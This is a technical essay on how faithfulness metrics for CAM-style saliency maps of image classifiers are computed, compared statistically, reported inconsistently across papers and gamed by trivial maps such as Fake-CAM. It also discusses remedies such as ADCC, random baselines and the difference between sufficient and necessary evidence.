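Demšar treats each data set as one observation because he wants to know whether an algorithm does better in general. The closest equivalent for Grad-CAM++ is to treat each of its seven comparisons as one observation. Winning all seven just meets the requirement in Demšar's table of critical values, but this overstates the evidence because the comparisons share networks and photographs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also did not choose the networks at random, and Grad-CAM did better on average drop on both the plant-disease and sign-language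 networks that other researchers tested later.

### Tests that use the size of the difference

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is a compromise between counting wins and averaging differences. It ranks the margins from smallest to largest, ignoring which method won, and adds up the ranks of the images each method won. In the six-image example, the margin of 0.01 gets rank 1, the three margins of 0.02 share ranks 2 to 4 and get 3 each, 0.04 gets rank 5 and 0.72 gets rank 6. A's total is 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 10, and B's is 5 + 6 = 11, so B is very slightly ahead even though A won four images to two. The margin of 0.72 on image 5 counts for more than any other, but it would count for just as much if it were 0.05. Demšar prefers this test to the sign test for comparing two methods because it is better at detecting real differences.

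A paired t-test uses the full size of every margin. It averages the per-image differences between the two methods and divides that average by its standard error. Image 5 dominates the average, which favors B by 0.115. With only six images, neither test gives good evidence for either method (the p-value is about 0.69 for the sign test and 0.39 for the t-test).

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) used paired t-tests to evaluate CASE, a method that tries to show what separates the predicted class from the classes the network most often confuses with it. They removed the 5% of pixels each map ranked highest and measured how far the network's confidence fell; a larger fall was better. For each network and data set, they sampled 1,000 validation images and kept the ones the network had classified correctly. They compared CASE with five older methods on four networks and reported the mean fall, the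 standard deviation and a p-value for each comparison.

The average drop in confidence shows how large the difference between methods is, which a win percentage does not. On VGG-19, for example, confidence fell by an average of 0.154 with LayerCAM and 0.132 with CASE. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001), but it is only about two percentage points of confidence.

Pairing matters because results vary so much from image to image. The standard deviations in these tests are larger than the means, typically around 0.25 for a mean fall of 0.13. Comparing two methods on each image removes the variation they share. The remaining variation can differ between comparisons, so a smaller gap can be stronger evidence. The gap between Score-CAM and CASE on VGG-19 was 0.016, with a p-value of 0.006. The gap between CASE and Grad-CAM++ on ConvNeXt was slightly larger at 0.018,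 but its p-value was 0.23.

A p-value from a two-sided test doesn't show which method did better, so it can be misread. Williamson and colleagues list Grad-CAM++ among the methods that significantly outperformed CASE on VGG-19. But in their results, the mean fall was 0.102 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.132 for CASE, so the significant difference favoured CASE.

Running many tests also makes false positives more likely. Comparing a method with five rivals on four networks takes 20 tests, and at a threshold of 0.05, one would be expected to be significant even if all the methods were equally good. *Should we use the post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) argues that multiple pairwise comparisons need a correction, whichever test they use. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For the CASE results, the threshold would become 0.0025, and only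 two of the five significant differences would remain significant, those with Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM on VGG-19. The correction is strict, so the other three may still be real.

The t-test is limited too, because it doesn't show how a lead is distributed across images. LayerCAM's lead on VGG-19 could come from a small advantage on most images or a large one on a few, and the mean and standard deviation for each method don't show which. The number of wins would help distinguish these cases, so a paper that reports a t-test has good reason to report the win percentage as well.

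### What to report with a win percentage

To interpret a win percentage, readers need at least the number of images and the number of ties. A confidence interval then shows how precise the percentage is. For 60 wins in 100 images, a 95% interval runs from roughly 50% to 70%, so the data are compatible with anything from an even match to one method being clearly better. For wins on 58.61% of 2,510 images, the interval runs from about 57% to 61%.

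The interval doesn't show how large the wins were, which takes the distribution of the margins. A histogram of the difference in O for every image would be ideal. A short table can do nearly as well by repeating the count with increasingly strict definitions of a win. For the six images, it looks like this:

| Smallest margin that counts as a win | A wins | B wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
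| 0.02 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

A's lead disappears when a win requires a margin of 0.03. Discarding all wins below one such threshold as noise can lose information. Demšar makes a good argument against the similar practice of counting only statistically significant wins. If one algorithm beat another on all of 1,000 data sets, but always by too little to be significant on any single one, it would be absurd to conclude that they were equally good. Small wins are informative when nearly all of them favor the same method. Showing the count at several thresholds preserves that information and also shows when a method's lead consists entirely of tiny margins.

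## Why the same method gets different scores in different papers

Published scores can be hard to compare even when the method, the classifier and the images all have the same names. For example, several papers report the average drop for Grad-CAM on VGG-16 with ImageNet photographs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured 46.56%, and *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the method of that name, reports a similar 47.8%. Other papers report values from 40% to 90%.

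| Source | Average drop | Confidence increase | Images | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | 46.56% | 13.42% | Validation set | Graded |
| Wang and colleagues, *Score-CAM* | 47.8% | 19.6% | 2,000 at random | Half the pixels muted |
| Poppi and colleagues | 66.42% | 5.92% | All 50,000 | Graded |
| Wang and colleagues, *SS-CAM* | 89.69% | 0.65% | 2,000 at random | Follows Grad-CAM++ |
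| Desai and Ramaswamy | 43.36% | 24.42% | Validation set | Top 30% of pixels |
| Desai and Ramaswamy | 40.28% | 26.20% | Validation set | Top 50% of pixels |

The confidence-increase scores range from 0.65% (13 of 2,000 images) to about 25%. Including the 40.4% that Zhang and colleagues found for whole Grad-CAM maps would widen the range.

The way a paper runs the test can affect its ranking of methods as well as the size of the numbers. The average drop that Poppi and colleagues report is about 20 points worse than the original for Grad-CAM but 4 points better for Grad-CAM++ (32.88% against 36.84%), whereas a test that was simply harsher would have made both scores worse. Grad-CAM++ is well ahead of Grad-CAM on average drop in both of those papers. In *Score-CAM* it leads by only 2.3 points and is slightly behind on confidence increase (18.9% against 19.6%), and in *SS-CAM* it is slightly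 behind on both.

### Differences the papers document

Wang and colleagues changed the mask in *Score-CAM* by limiting the number of pixels with a positive weight, so that 50% of each image's pixels were muted. They don't specify whether the remaining pixels kept their full brightness or were still multiplied by their weights.

Desai and Ramaswamy give the best evidence on how much such a cut-off matters, because they varied only the cut-off. Going from the top 30% of pixels to the top 50% improved Grad-CAM's average drop on VGG-16 by about 3 points and its confidence increase by about 2. On AlexNet, both scores changed by less than a point. These effects are small compared with the gaps between papers. Even the two tests that hid half the pixels gave average drops 7.5 points apart, so something besides the cut-off must have changed.

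The papers also used different samples of images. Poppi and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations for choosing images at random, which makes the results hard to replicate. That is a fair complaint, but the luck of the draw can't explain the large gaps. The drop on a single image is between 0 and 100%, so the standard deviation is at most about 50 points. For a random sample of 2,000 images, the standard error of the average is then at most

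50 / √2000 ≈ 1.1 points

Scores from two such samples would rarely differ by more than about 3 points if everything else were the same, but the *Score-CAM* and *SS-CAM* figures differ by 42 points.

A rule for selecting images could have a larger effect. Couairon and colleagues, for example, tested only photographs that the network had classified correctly. The network was probably more confident about those to begin with, which left less room for its confidence to increase.

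Even "VGG-16" can mean more than one classifier. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used the version from the Caffe software library, while Wang and colleagues used PyTorch's. The two have the same architecture but different trained weights, so they might react differently to a darkened image. None of these papers tested both versions, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### How the map becomes a mask

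The remaining choices are likely causes at best, because the papers either leave them out or describe them too briefly.

The first is how to scale the map. Grad-CAM's raw weights have no natural unit, and the largest might be 0.04 on one image and 12 on another. The usual remedy is min–max scaling:

scaled weight = (weight − smallest weight) / (largest weight − smallest weight)

If three pixels have a brightness of 200 and raw weights of 0, 0.01 and 0.04, multiplying by the raw weights gives 0, 2 and 8, which is practically black. After scaling, the weights are 0, 0.25 and 1, and the pixels become 0, 50 and 200. Skipping the scaling when the raw weights are small would push average drop towards 100% and confidence increase towards zero.

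The *SS-CAM* results look a lot like this. All six methods had average drops between 89.01% and 90.92%, and none raised confidence on more than 0.65% of images. Wang and colleagues give the min–max formula as part of how their method draws a map, but they don't mention whether they scaled the finished maps before testing them. A missing scaling step is only one possible explanation, but such similar scores for six methods suggest that something common to all the masked images caused most of the drop in confidence.

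It is also unclear whether the maps were scaled in the original experiments. Chattopadhyay and colleagues mention min–max scaling only for a separate test of how well the maps locate objects, where they call it a modification. Taken literally, their wording implies that they calculated their average drops from unscaled maps.

Scaling can also favour one method over another. If a map gives one spot a raw weight of 10 and the rest of the object a weight of 2, scaling leaves most of the object at about 20% of its original brightness. A flatter map would leave the object much brighter.

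The gap between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ in one location test depended on which pixels were counted. Using PASCAL VOC 2012, Chattopadhyay and colleagues scored each map's overlap with the object's bounding box from 0 to 1. When they counted every pixel with a positive weight, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.34 and Grad-CAM 0.33. When they counted only pixels with more than half the maximum weight, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.28 and Grad-CAM 0.16. The two methods' maps covered the object about equally well, but Grad-CAM's faded faster away from its brightest point.

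This fading lowers the score under a graded mask, because a faint pixel stays dark even if it is on the object. It doesn't affect the score under a mask that keeps every selected pixel at full brightness. This may partly explain Grad-CAM++'s large lead in the graded test by Poppi and colleagues. They also measured the total weight in each map, as a percentage of the maximum possible, and found 15.65% for Grad-CAM and 26.33% for Grad-CAM++ on VGG-16. Grad-CAM's masked images were therefore probably much darker.

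### Black or grey

Before an image enters the network, software normalises it by subtracting an average value from each colour channel and dividing by a standard deviation. For the red channel in *Score-CAM*, where brightness runs from 0 to 1, these are 0.485 and 0.229. Masking can come before or after this step, with different results:

| Red value in the photograph | Weight | Masked before normalising | Masked after normalising |
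|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (bright) | 0 | 0 | 0.485 |
| 0.90 (bright) | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 0 (black) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.24 |

(The last two columns are converted back to the photograph's scale.)

Masking an image before normalising it turns hidden pixels black. Masking it afterwards turns them brownish grey, the average colour of the training images, and a partial mask weight lightens dark pixels. The paper by Poppi and colleagues and the two by Wang and colleagues describe their normalisation, but none specifies the order. A network may well lose less confidence on the grey version because its inputs are closer to average, but the papers don't test this.

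So the order of the two steps determines the fill value, sometimes without anyone having chosen it. Researchers can also choose a fill deliberately, such as a blurred copy of the photograph. Blurring leaves broad shapes and colours visible, so confidence would tend to fall less than with a black fill, even for a poor map.

### Which class, and which number

Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured confidence in the class the classifier predicted. Other papers refer only to a "target class", which could also mean the correct one. The choice matters whenever the classifier is wrong. Suppose it gives a photograph of a boxer 0.70 for "bulldog" and 0.10 for "boxer". A map for "bulldog" might lower that class to 0.56, a drop of 20%, while a map for "boxer" might raise that class to 0.15, which counts as an increase. Using the correct class would probably produce more increases, because confidence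 in it often starts low. Average drop could rise or fall, since a fall from 0.10 to 0.02 is small in absolute terms but counts as 80%.

Y and O can be raw class scores instead of probabilities. Desai and Ramaswamy calculated the metrics both ways for the same ResNet-50 maps, keeping the top 20% of pixels. Each cell lists Ablation-CAM first and Grad-CAM second.

| Score | From probabilities | From raw scores |
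|---|---|---|
| Average drop | 31.01 / 31.70 | 19.96 / 21.41 |
| Confidence increase | 29.70 / 29.93 | 21.67 / 21.27 |
| Win percentage | 40.06 / 34.75 | 46.78 / 36.05 |

Ablation-CAM's lead in wins grows from 5.3 to 10.7 points when raw scores replace probabilities. The winner on confidence increase also changes, although the margins are too small to matter. A paper could honestly report a win percentage of either 40% or 47% for these maps.

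Part of the difference is in the ties, which occurred on 25.2% of images with probabilities and 17.2% with raw scores. Rises were also more common with probabilities. This pattern would make sense if Desai and Ramaswamy set every rise to zero, which creates extra ties, but they don't state their rule.

Average drop has a further problem when it is computed from raw scores. Adding 20 to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the average drop. A fall from 20 to 16 is a 20% drop, but after the addition it becomes a fall from 40 to 36, which is a 10% drop. Confidence increase and win percentage would stay the same, since adding a constant doesn't affect which score is higher.

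### Figures that can't be right

Some discrepancies are probably errors. *IS-CAM* (Naidu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) tested Score-CAM on VGG-16 with 2,000 random ImageNet images, the same basic set-up as in *SS-CAM*, which Naidu also co-wrote. *SS-CAM* reports an average drop of 90.07% and a confidence increase of 0.60% for Score-CAM, while *IS-CAM* reports 66.03% and 51.85%.

The second pair is impossible under the formulas printed in the paper. If confidence rose on 51.85% of images, those images each contribute a drop of zero. Even if the classifier lost all its confidence on every other image, the average drop could be at most 48.15%. In general,

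average drop + confidence increase ≤ 100%

All six pairs that Naidu and colleagues report for VGG-16 and ResNet break this limit, while their three for SqueezeNet do not. The VGG-16 results also give the same figure, 52.35%, for the confidence increase of their own method and for its win percentage against Score-CAM. This could be a coincidence or a copying mistake.

The limit is a quick check on any paper that reports both scores as percentages. The *SS-CAM* results pass it, but passing doesn't show that the figures are correct.

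### Opposite tests with the same names

In *Canonical Saliency Maps*, John and colleagues kept the usual names for all three scores, although their test darkens the highlighted parts of a face. With H for the map and I for the image, their masked image is

(1 − H) × I

A good map should now destroy the classifier's confidence, so a *high* average drop and a *low* confidence increase are better.

Suppose a classifier's confidence is 0.80 on a full image of a face. With a good map, it falls to 0.72 when only the highlighted parts are visible and to 0.20 when they are hidden. The drop is 10% in the usual test and 75% in the reversed one. Both are good results, but copying the 75% into a table of ordinary average drops would make the method look very poor.

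John and colleagues reversed the test because face networks use the face as a whole. An image showing only the eyes and nose can get low confidence even if those were the most important features, while hiding small regions leaves enough of the face for the network to use. But a reader who sees only the names of the scores can't tell which test produced them.

### What a paper has to state

For another researcher to compare figures with those in a paper, the paper needs to specify:

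- the exact version of the network, and the layer that the maps come from;
- the list of images, and whether it includes ones that the classifier got wrong;
- whether the class is the predicted or the correct one, and whether Y and O are probabilities or raw scores;
- how the map was enlarged and scaled, including what happens when every weight is zero and the min–max formula divides by zero;
- whether the mask keeps or hides the highlighted region, whether it is graded, and what percentage of pixels any cut-off selects;
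- the fill value, and whether masking comes before or after normalisation;
- for win percentages, whether rises are set to zero and how ties count.

Published code would settle most of these questions. When the settings are missing, it is safest to rerun all the methods under one protocol. Researchers can first check their code by trying to reproduce a result from a paper whose settings are known.

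## Large maps and meaningless maps that score well

Methods run under the same protocol can still highlight areas of different sizes. Showing a classifier more of a photograph rarely lowers its confidence, so a map that highlights a larger area, or highlights it more brightly, has an advantage whether or not it highlights the right things. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* that average drop therefore doesn't penalise a map for including irrelevant regions.

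Suppose a network recognises a boxer dog by its face, with a confidence of 0.80 on the full photograph. Map A shows only the face, and the confidence falls to 0.70. Map B shows the face and half the lawn, and the confidence falls only to 0.76, perhaps because the picture now looks more like an ordinary photograph. B has the smaller drop (5% against 12.5%) and wins the comparison on this image, although most of what it highlights had nothing to do with the decision. B would lose this advantage only if the extra area contained a distractor, such as a tennis ball.

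Poppi and colleagues' results for six networks fit this objection. On all six, Grad-CAM++ maps had more total weight than Grad-CAM maps and a lower average drop. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ maps had 43.99% of the maximum possible weight and an average drop of 12.82%, while Grad-CAM maps had 22.24% of the maximum weight and an average drop of 32.99%. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Score-CAM maps had less weight than Grad-CAM++ maps on five of the six networks and a lower average drop on all six.

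### The reply in the Grad-CAM++ paper

Chattopadhyay and colleagues saw the objection coming. They agreed that a larger visible area should mean a smaller drop, and ran a further test to find out whether this explained their results. It uses a threshold θ, which they varied from 0 to 1 in equal steps:

1. For each map, find the value γ that a share θ of its pixel weights fall below.
2. Turn every pixel with a weight below γ black and leave the others at full brightness.
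3. Run the classifier and record O/Y, the share of its original confidence that remains.
4. Average over the images, then repeat for the next θ.

At θ = 0.7, both methods should show their top 30% of pixels. The test therefore controls for both the number of visible pixels and their brightness, unlike the graded mask in the main experiments. Chattopadhyay and colleagues reported that Grad-CAM++ did at least as well as Grad-CAM at every θ. They plotted the result but gave no numbers in the text, so it is hard to tell how much of Grad-CAM++'s original lead remained.

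The areas also may not have matched. The paper takes γ from the distribution of "each explanation region's pixel values", which could mean the whole map or only the part with positive weights. In a 224×224 image (50,176 pixels), one map could have positive weights on 20,000 pixels and another on 40,000. If only those pixels count, θ = 0.5 would leave 10,000 visible for the first map and 20,000 for the second, so the larger map would keep its advantage.

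If all the pixels count, a different problem appears at low thresholds. More than half of the first map is zero, so at θ = 0.5 its γ is also zero. No weight is below zero, so the rule hides nothing, which would help the smaller map. The ambiguity may not have mattered much for these two methods, because their positive regions overlapped the objects' bounding boxes almost equally in the paper's location test.

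### An equal-area test with a different result

Desai and Ramaswamy tested the objection again in the supplement to their Ablation-CAM paper. They argued that Grad-CAM++ had scored better in the original experiments because its maps covered more area, so they gave every method the same number of pixels. Each cell shows average drop first and confidence increase second.

| Network and pixels shown | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Ablation-CAM |
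|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, top 30% | 43.36 / 24.42 | 60.01 / 13.26 | 38.85 / 25.87 |
| VGG-16, top 50% | 40.28 / 26.20 | 53.29 / 15.72 | 34.45 / 28.79 |
| AlexNet, top 20% | 80.65 / 9.73 | 78.16 / 10.60 | 76.38 / 11.88 |
| AlexNet, top 30% | 81.32 / 9.55 | 79.34 / 10.12 | 77.19 / 11.52 |
| AlexNet, top 50% | 80.42 / 10.11 | 79.36 / 10.18 | 76.62 / 11.87 |

On VGG-16, Grad-CAM++ led by about 10 points on average drop in its own paper, but it trails by almost 17 with the top 30% of pixels. On AlexNet it still leads, but by between 1 and 2.5 points, down from 20 originally. Both changes are in the direction we would expect if the area objection is right.

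The rows above combine two sets of results, because Desai and Ramaswamy compared Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ with Ablation-CAM in separate tables. Ablation-CAM's averages are identical in both, which suggests that the images and settings were the same. Desai and Ramaswamy were also promoting Ablation-CAM as their own method, which is a good reason to be cautious about its first place but a weaker reason to doubt which of its rivals came second.

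They wrote that they left out ResNet-50 and Inception because Grad-CAM++ is equivalent to Grad-CAM on networks without fully connected layers. The printed formulas don't support this. Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients on any network, while Grad-CAM includes them in its average. Poppi and colleagues ran both methods on ResNet-50 and got maps with very different total weights. An equal-area test on a ResNet would have been informative, since many later comparisons use ResNets.

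The VGG-16 result also conflicts with the curve in the Grad-CAM++ paper, where Grad-CAM++ matched or beat Grad-CAM at every threshold. In the *Score-CAM* test, which muted half of each image's pixels, the two methods were nearly level. The experiments may have differed in the networks' trained weights and in how they treated brightness. There is good evidence that area accounted for part of Grad-CAM++'s original lead, but poor evidence about which method ranks the pixels better.

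Showing a fixed area, such as the top 30% of pixels, tests only how a map ranks the pixels and discards what it indicated about how much of the image mattered. If the network used a bird that fills 5% of the picture, even a perfect map has to include background covering another 25%, and if the network used a landscape that fills 80%, the map has to leave most of it out. Repeating the test at several sizes, as Desai and Ramaswamy did, reduces this problem.

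### Fake-CAM

Poppi and colleagues took the area objection to its limit with the map that hides only a corner of the image, which they called Fake-CAM. Its weight is 0 at one pixel in the top left corner and 1 everywhere else. The map is trivial, meaning it is made without using the classifier, and it is the same for every photograph.

The missing pixel matters because a map that hid nothing could never raise confidence. Blackening that one pixel raises confidence slightly on many images, and the metric counts each slight rise as much as a large one.

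On VGG-16, Fake-CAM had an average drop of 0.15% and a confidence increase of 45.51%. Score-CAM, the best of the real methods, managed 26.13% and 24.75%. Poppi and colleagues write that Fake-CAM beats the real methods on both scores for every network they tested. This is true of average drop, where it never exceeded 0.38% and no real method got below 5.37%. It isn't quite true of confidence increase:

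| Network | Fake-CAM | Score-CAM | Grad-CAM | Estimated wins for Fake-CAM over Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 45.51% | 24.75% | 5.92% | 94% |
| ResNet-18 | 45.37% | 40.41% | 16.63% | 83% |
| ResNet-50 | 47.54% | 46.00% | 24.27% | 76% |
| ResNet-101 | 43.98% | 47.93% | 29.35% | 71% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 46.70% | 45.70% | 29.42% | 71% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 42.43% | 47.70% | 36.37% | 64% |

Score-CAM has a higher confidence increase than the meaningless map on ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101, and Grad-CAM++ beats it by 0.2 points on ResNeXt-101. These exceptions don't make the score reliable, because a researcher who saw 47.93% for one method and 43.98% for another couldn't tell that the second map was meaningless.

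The last column is an inference, since Poppi and colleagues didn't report win percentages. As with a map that hides nothing, a rival can beat Fake-CAM almost only by raising confidence. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM did so on 5.92% of images, and Fake-CAM should therefore win on about

100% − 5.92% ≈ 94%

The estimate could be slightly off, because Grad-CAM's O may be very close to Y on some images. Still, a map with no information in it would probably have beaten Grad-CAM on a larger share of images than Grad-CAM++ did on the same kind of network (70.72%).

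A real method can produce maps that partly resemble Fake-CAM's, though no one would publish Fake-CAM itself as an explanation. Making a map broader or flatter, such as by smoothing it or raising its faint weights, brings the masked image closer to the original. This would tend to improve average drop, whether or not the map becomes more faithful.

### ADCC, a score that penalises size

To deal with this, Poppi and colleagues proposed a combined score, Average DCC or ADCC, which has three parts:

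- *Coherency* measures whether a map stays the same when its method is run again on the masked image. It is the correlation between the old map and the new one, rescaled so that a perfect match is 1, no correlation is 0.5 and a perfect reversal is 0.
- *Complexity* is the map's total weight as a share of the maximum possible. Lower is better.
- Average drop is the usual score.

ADCC is their harmonic mean, with the last two turned round so that higher is better:

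ADCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop))

For Score-CAM on VGG-16, coherency was 0.9383, complexity 0.2027 and average drop 0.2613, which gives

3 / (1/0.9383 + 1/0.7973 + 1/0.7387) ≈ 0.817, or 81.7%

A harmonic mean stays close to the lowest of its parts, so good results on the other parts can't make up for a very bad one. Fake-CAM has perfect coherency, because its map never changes, and almost no drop. But its complexity is 1 − 1/50,176, nearly the maximum, so its ADCC falls to about 0.01%. An ordinary average of the three parts would have given Fake-CAM 66.6% on VGG-16 and Grad-CAM only 62.4%.

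Penalising map size, as ADCC does, also changes the ranking of the real methods. Grad-CAM++ has a much higher ADCC than Grad-CAM on VGG-16 (75.65% against 53.52%), but the two are nearly level on ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, where Grad-CAM++ is far ahead on average drop. On ResNeXt-101, Grad-CAM has the highest ADCC (77.62%, against 75.60% for Score-CAM), although its average drop is more than four times that of Score-CAM (24.12% against 5.37%).

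Whether Grad-CAM deserves first place there depends on an assumption built into the formula, that a smaller map is better. This is reasonable if two maps identify the same evidence and one of them adds irrelevant background. It is wrong if the network really used a large area. Suppose a network recognises a forest from trees that cover 60% of the picture. A faithful map with full weight on those trees, perfect coherency and no drop at all would score

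3 / (1 + 1/0.4 + 1) ≈ 66.7%

An equally faithful map of an object that covers 20% of the picture would score 92.3% on ADCC. The forest map would rank below most of the real methods in the VGG-16 test because it correctly shows that the network used most of the scene.

The formula also weights the three parts equally, with no obvious justification. Coherency measures how consistent a method is, and a method can be consistently wrong. Complexity measures a map's total weight, not its number of pixels, so dimming a map lowers it. In 2026, Domeniconi and colleagues used this to get an undeserved high score on ADCC too, with a nearly uniform map at half strength.

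ADCC has nevertheless become a common way to rank methods. *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (Pham, 2023) includes a table of ADCC scores in which Recipro-CAM, a method that tests one position of the feature maps at a time, comes first with 81.38%. Pham took the figures from the Recipro-CAM researchers' own reports, and the table doesn't name a network. The figures for the older methods match those that Poppi and colleagues obtained on ResNet-101. Score-CAM had already reached 81.66% on VGG-16, so a high ADCC is no easier to interpret than a low average drop unless the network is known.

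### Random weights as a baseline

A score such as 76% is also hard to interpret without knowing what a bad map would get. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) includes a baseline called RandomCAM, which combines the network's feature maps as Grad-CAM does but gives each one a random weight between −1 and 1. The weights have no connection with the class, though the resulting map is not quite trivial because the feature maps come from the classifier.

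On ResNet-18, RandomCAM had an ADCC of 45.36% against Grad-CAM's 77.10%, an average drop of 71.15% against 18.73%, and a confidence increase of 6.64% against 33.77%. The scores therefore differ between real and random weights on this network, as they should. But part of the gap may again come from size, since RandomCAM's maps had only about half the total weight of Grad-CAM's (20.24% against 38.84%). A random baseline with the same area as the real maps would be a fairer test.

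RandomCAM's figures on VGG-16 are also close to those Poppi and colleagues published for Grad-CAM. The random weights had an average drop of 72.39% and a confidence increase of 4.64%, compared with 66.42% and 5.92% for Grad-CAM. Cai's own run of Grad-CAM on VGG-16 had a far better average drop of 22.67%, so the protocols must have differed. But a reader with only Poppi and colleagues' paper couldn't have known how close its Grad-CAM figures were to what random weights can achieve.

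The random-weights baseline was harder to beat on Swin Transformers, a family of vision transformers. When Cai took the maps from the first normalisation layer of the last block, most methods did no better than random weights on ADCC or confidence increase. With maps from a later layer, every method did better than random weights. Either the maps from the earlier layer carried little information about the class, or the scores couldn't detect it.

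Two methods beat random weights at the earlier layer, but Cai doubts that even they explain the network's decisions, because they tend to highlight whatever is in the foreground. One of Cai's examples uses a photograph of a dog and a cat, and the class to explain is a flower that the network considers very unlikely. A good map for the flower should avoid both animals. A method that highlights them could still score well on ordinary photographs, where the foreground object is usually the predicted class.

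### Methods that use the score to build the map

A method can also do well because its maps come from the same kind of measurement as the test. Score-CAM is the best-known case. For each feature map in the chosen layer, it does the following:

1. Enlarge the feature map to the size of the image and scale it to run from 0 to 1.
2. Multiply it into the photograph and run the classifier on the result.
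3. Subtract the class score for a baseline image. The difference determines the feature map's weight.

It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and combines the feature maps into the final map. The second step is the same operation used to compute average drop and confidence increase on the finished map. Wang and colleagues call the difference in the third step an "Increase of Confidence" and acknowledge that the two scores are similar in concept. According to *Poly-CAM* (2022), SS-CAM and IS-CAM weight their feature maps the same way.

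In the original test, Score-CAM had an average drop of 31.5% and a confidence increase of 30.6%. The next-best average drop was 45.5%, for Grad-CAM++, and the next-best confidence increase was 19.6%, for Grad-CAM. Unlike Score-CAM, those two methods compute their maps from gradients, without running the model on masked images, so the comparison favours Score-CAM from the start.

The advantage is not guaranteed, because Score-CAM measures each feature map separately and does not test them in combination. RISE, another method in the same test, builds its maps from the classifier's confidence on many randomly masked copies of the image. Its average drop was 47.0%, about the same as Grad-CAM's 47.8%, and its confidence increase was lower (14.0% against 19.6%).

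Opti-CAM removes this gap because it adjusts its weights using the finished masked image. *Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping* (Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues, 2025) goes further. Its system, SyCAM, lets the user choose any score for saliency maps and automatically generates formulas that combine feature maps to do well on it. If the user chose average drop, a low average drop would be no more independent as evidence than Opti-CAM's high scores.

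These methods have a reasonable defence, because a gradient describes how the class score would respond to a tiny change, which can be a poor guide to what happens when a whole region disappears. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with three feature maps from one photograph. Grad-CAM gave the greatest weight to the map that covered the animal's head, but showing only that region raised the class score least. Score-CAM measures the response directly, so the network does respond to the regions it finds. If someone wants to know which part of a picture is enough to make the network confident, searching for that part is the right approach.

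Using the same measurement as evidence that the method is better than others is harder to justify, so a test based on something the method didn't use helps. Poppi and colleagues also ran a deletion test, which removes the most important pixels first, whereas Score-CAM chooses its weights by showing regions. Score-CAM had the best deletion result of the real methods on four of the six networks and the second best on the other two, while Fake-CAM came last on all six. The test still depends on how the classifier reacts to damaged images, but it supports Score-CAM better than its average drop does.

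## Which part of faithfulness the scores test

Deletion gave partly separate evidence about Score-CAM because hiding a region is a different test from showing it. Each test covers only part of what makes a map faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They wrote about language models, but the distinction applies equally to saliency maps. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), an explanation can be plausible even if it is unfaithful and the prediction is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this combination dangerous and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation unrelated to how the model reached it.

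Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's opinions of an explanation should not count as evidence of its faithfulness. Anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Better decisions by users aren't evidence either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the nicer-looking explanations, even though none of the explanations reflected the model's reasoning.

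Localisation, or how well the bright area of a map covers the object, is a separate property, and *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lists its metrics separately from those for faithfulness. The two are easy to confuse in medicine. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) points out that a heat map may overlap with a lesion because of the structure of the image or the way it was prepared, even if the network used other evidence.

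A faithful map can also highlight something irrelevant to the task. *AGRI-Fidelity* (Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that detect disease in poultry from sound recordings, where the hum of a ventilation system can become a shortcut. If a network relies on the hum, a faithful map should highlight it, and may score well on average drop and confidence increase as a result. A good score would be correct as a measure of faithfulness, but it wouldn't show that the network's diagnosis is reliable.

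### From a good score to a faithful map

No one can observe a network's reasoning directly, so researchers have to infer faithfulness from something they can measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that the available measures rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. For the masking scores, the inference goes like this:

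1. The classifier keeps its confidence on the masked image.
2. Therefore, the highlighted region is sufficient for the prediction.
3. Therefore, the map shows what the classifier used in the full image.

Line 1 is a measurement. Line 2 follows from it only if masking does nothing except remove evidence. Line 3 follows from line 2 only if a region that is enough for the prediction is also all that the classifier used. This last assumption fails even if masking works perfectly.

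### Sufficient, necessary and used

Suppose a network gives "boxer" a confidence of 0.90 on each of two full photographs. The first shows two boxer dogs, and either one is enough for that score. The second shows one boxer, and the network needs both its face and its long legs to tell it from a bulldog. The made-up figures below show the confidence when only the highlighted region is visible and when only that region is hidden.

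| Photograph | Highlighted region | Only this region visible | Only this region hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two boxers | Left dog | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Two boxers | Both dogs | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| One boxer | Face | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| One boxer | Face and legs | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The map of the left dog has an average drop of zero, a perfect score, although it omits half the evidence. Hiding the left dog also changes nothing, because the right one is still visible. A necessity test therefore gives this map the worst possible result, the same as for a map of the lawn.

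The map of the face has the opposite problem. Its drop is 56% because the model loses confidence when it sees only the face, even though the prediction fails when the face is hidden.

Both photographs violate the assumption that different parts of the input contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of heat maps rely on this assumption, but they don't endorse it.

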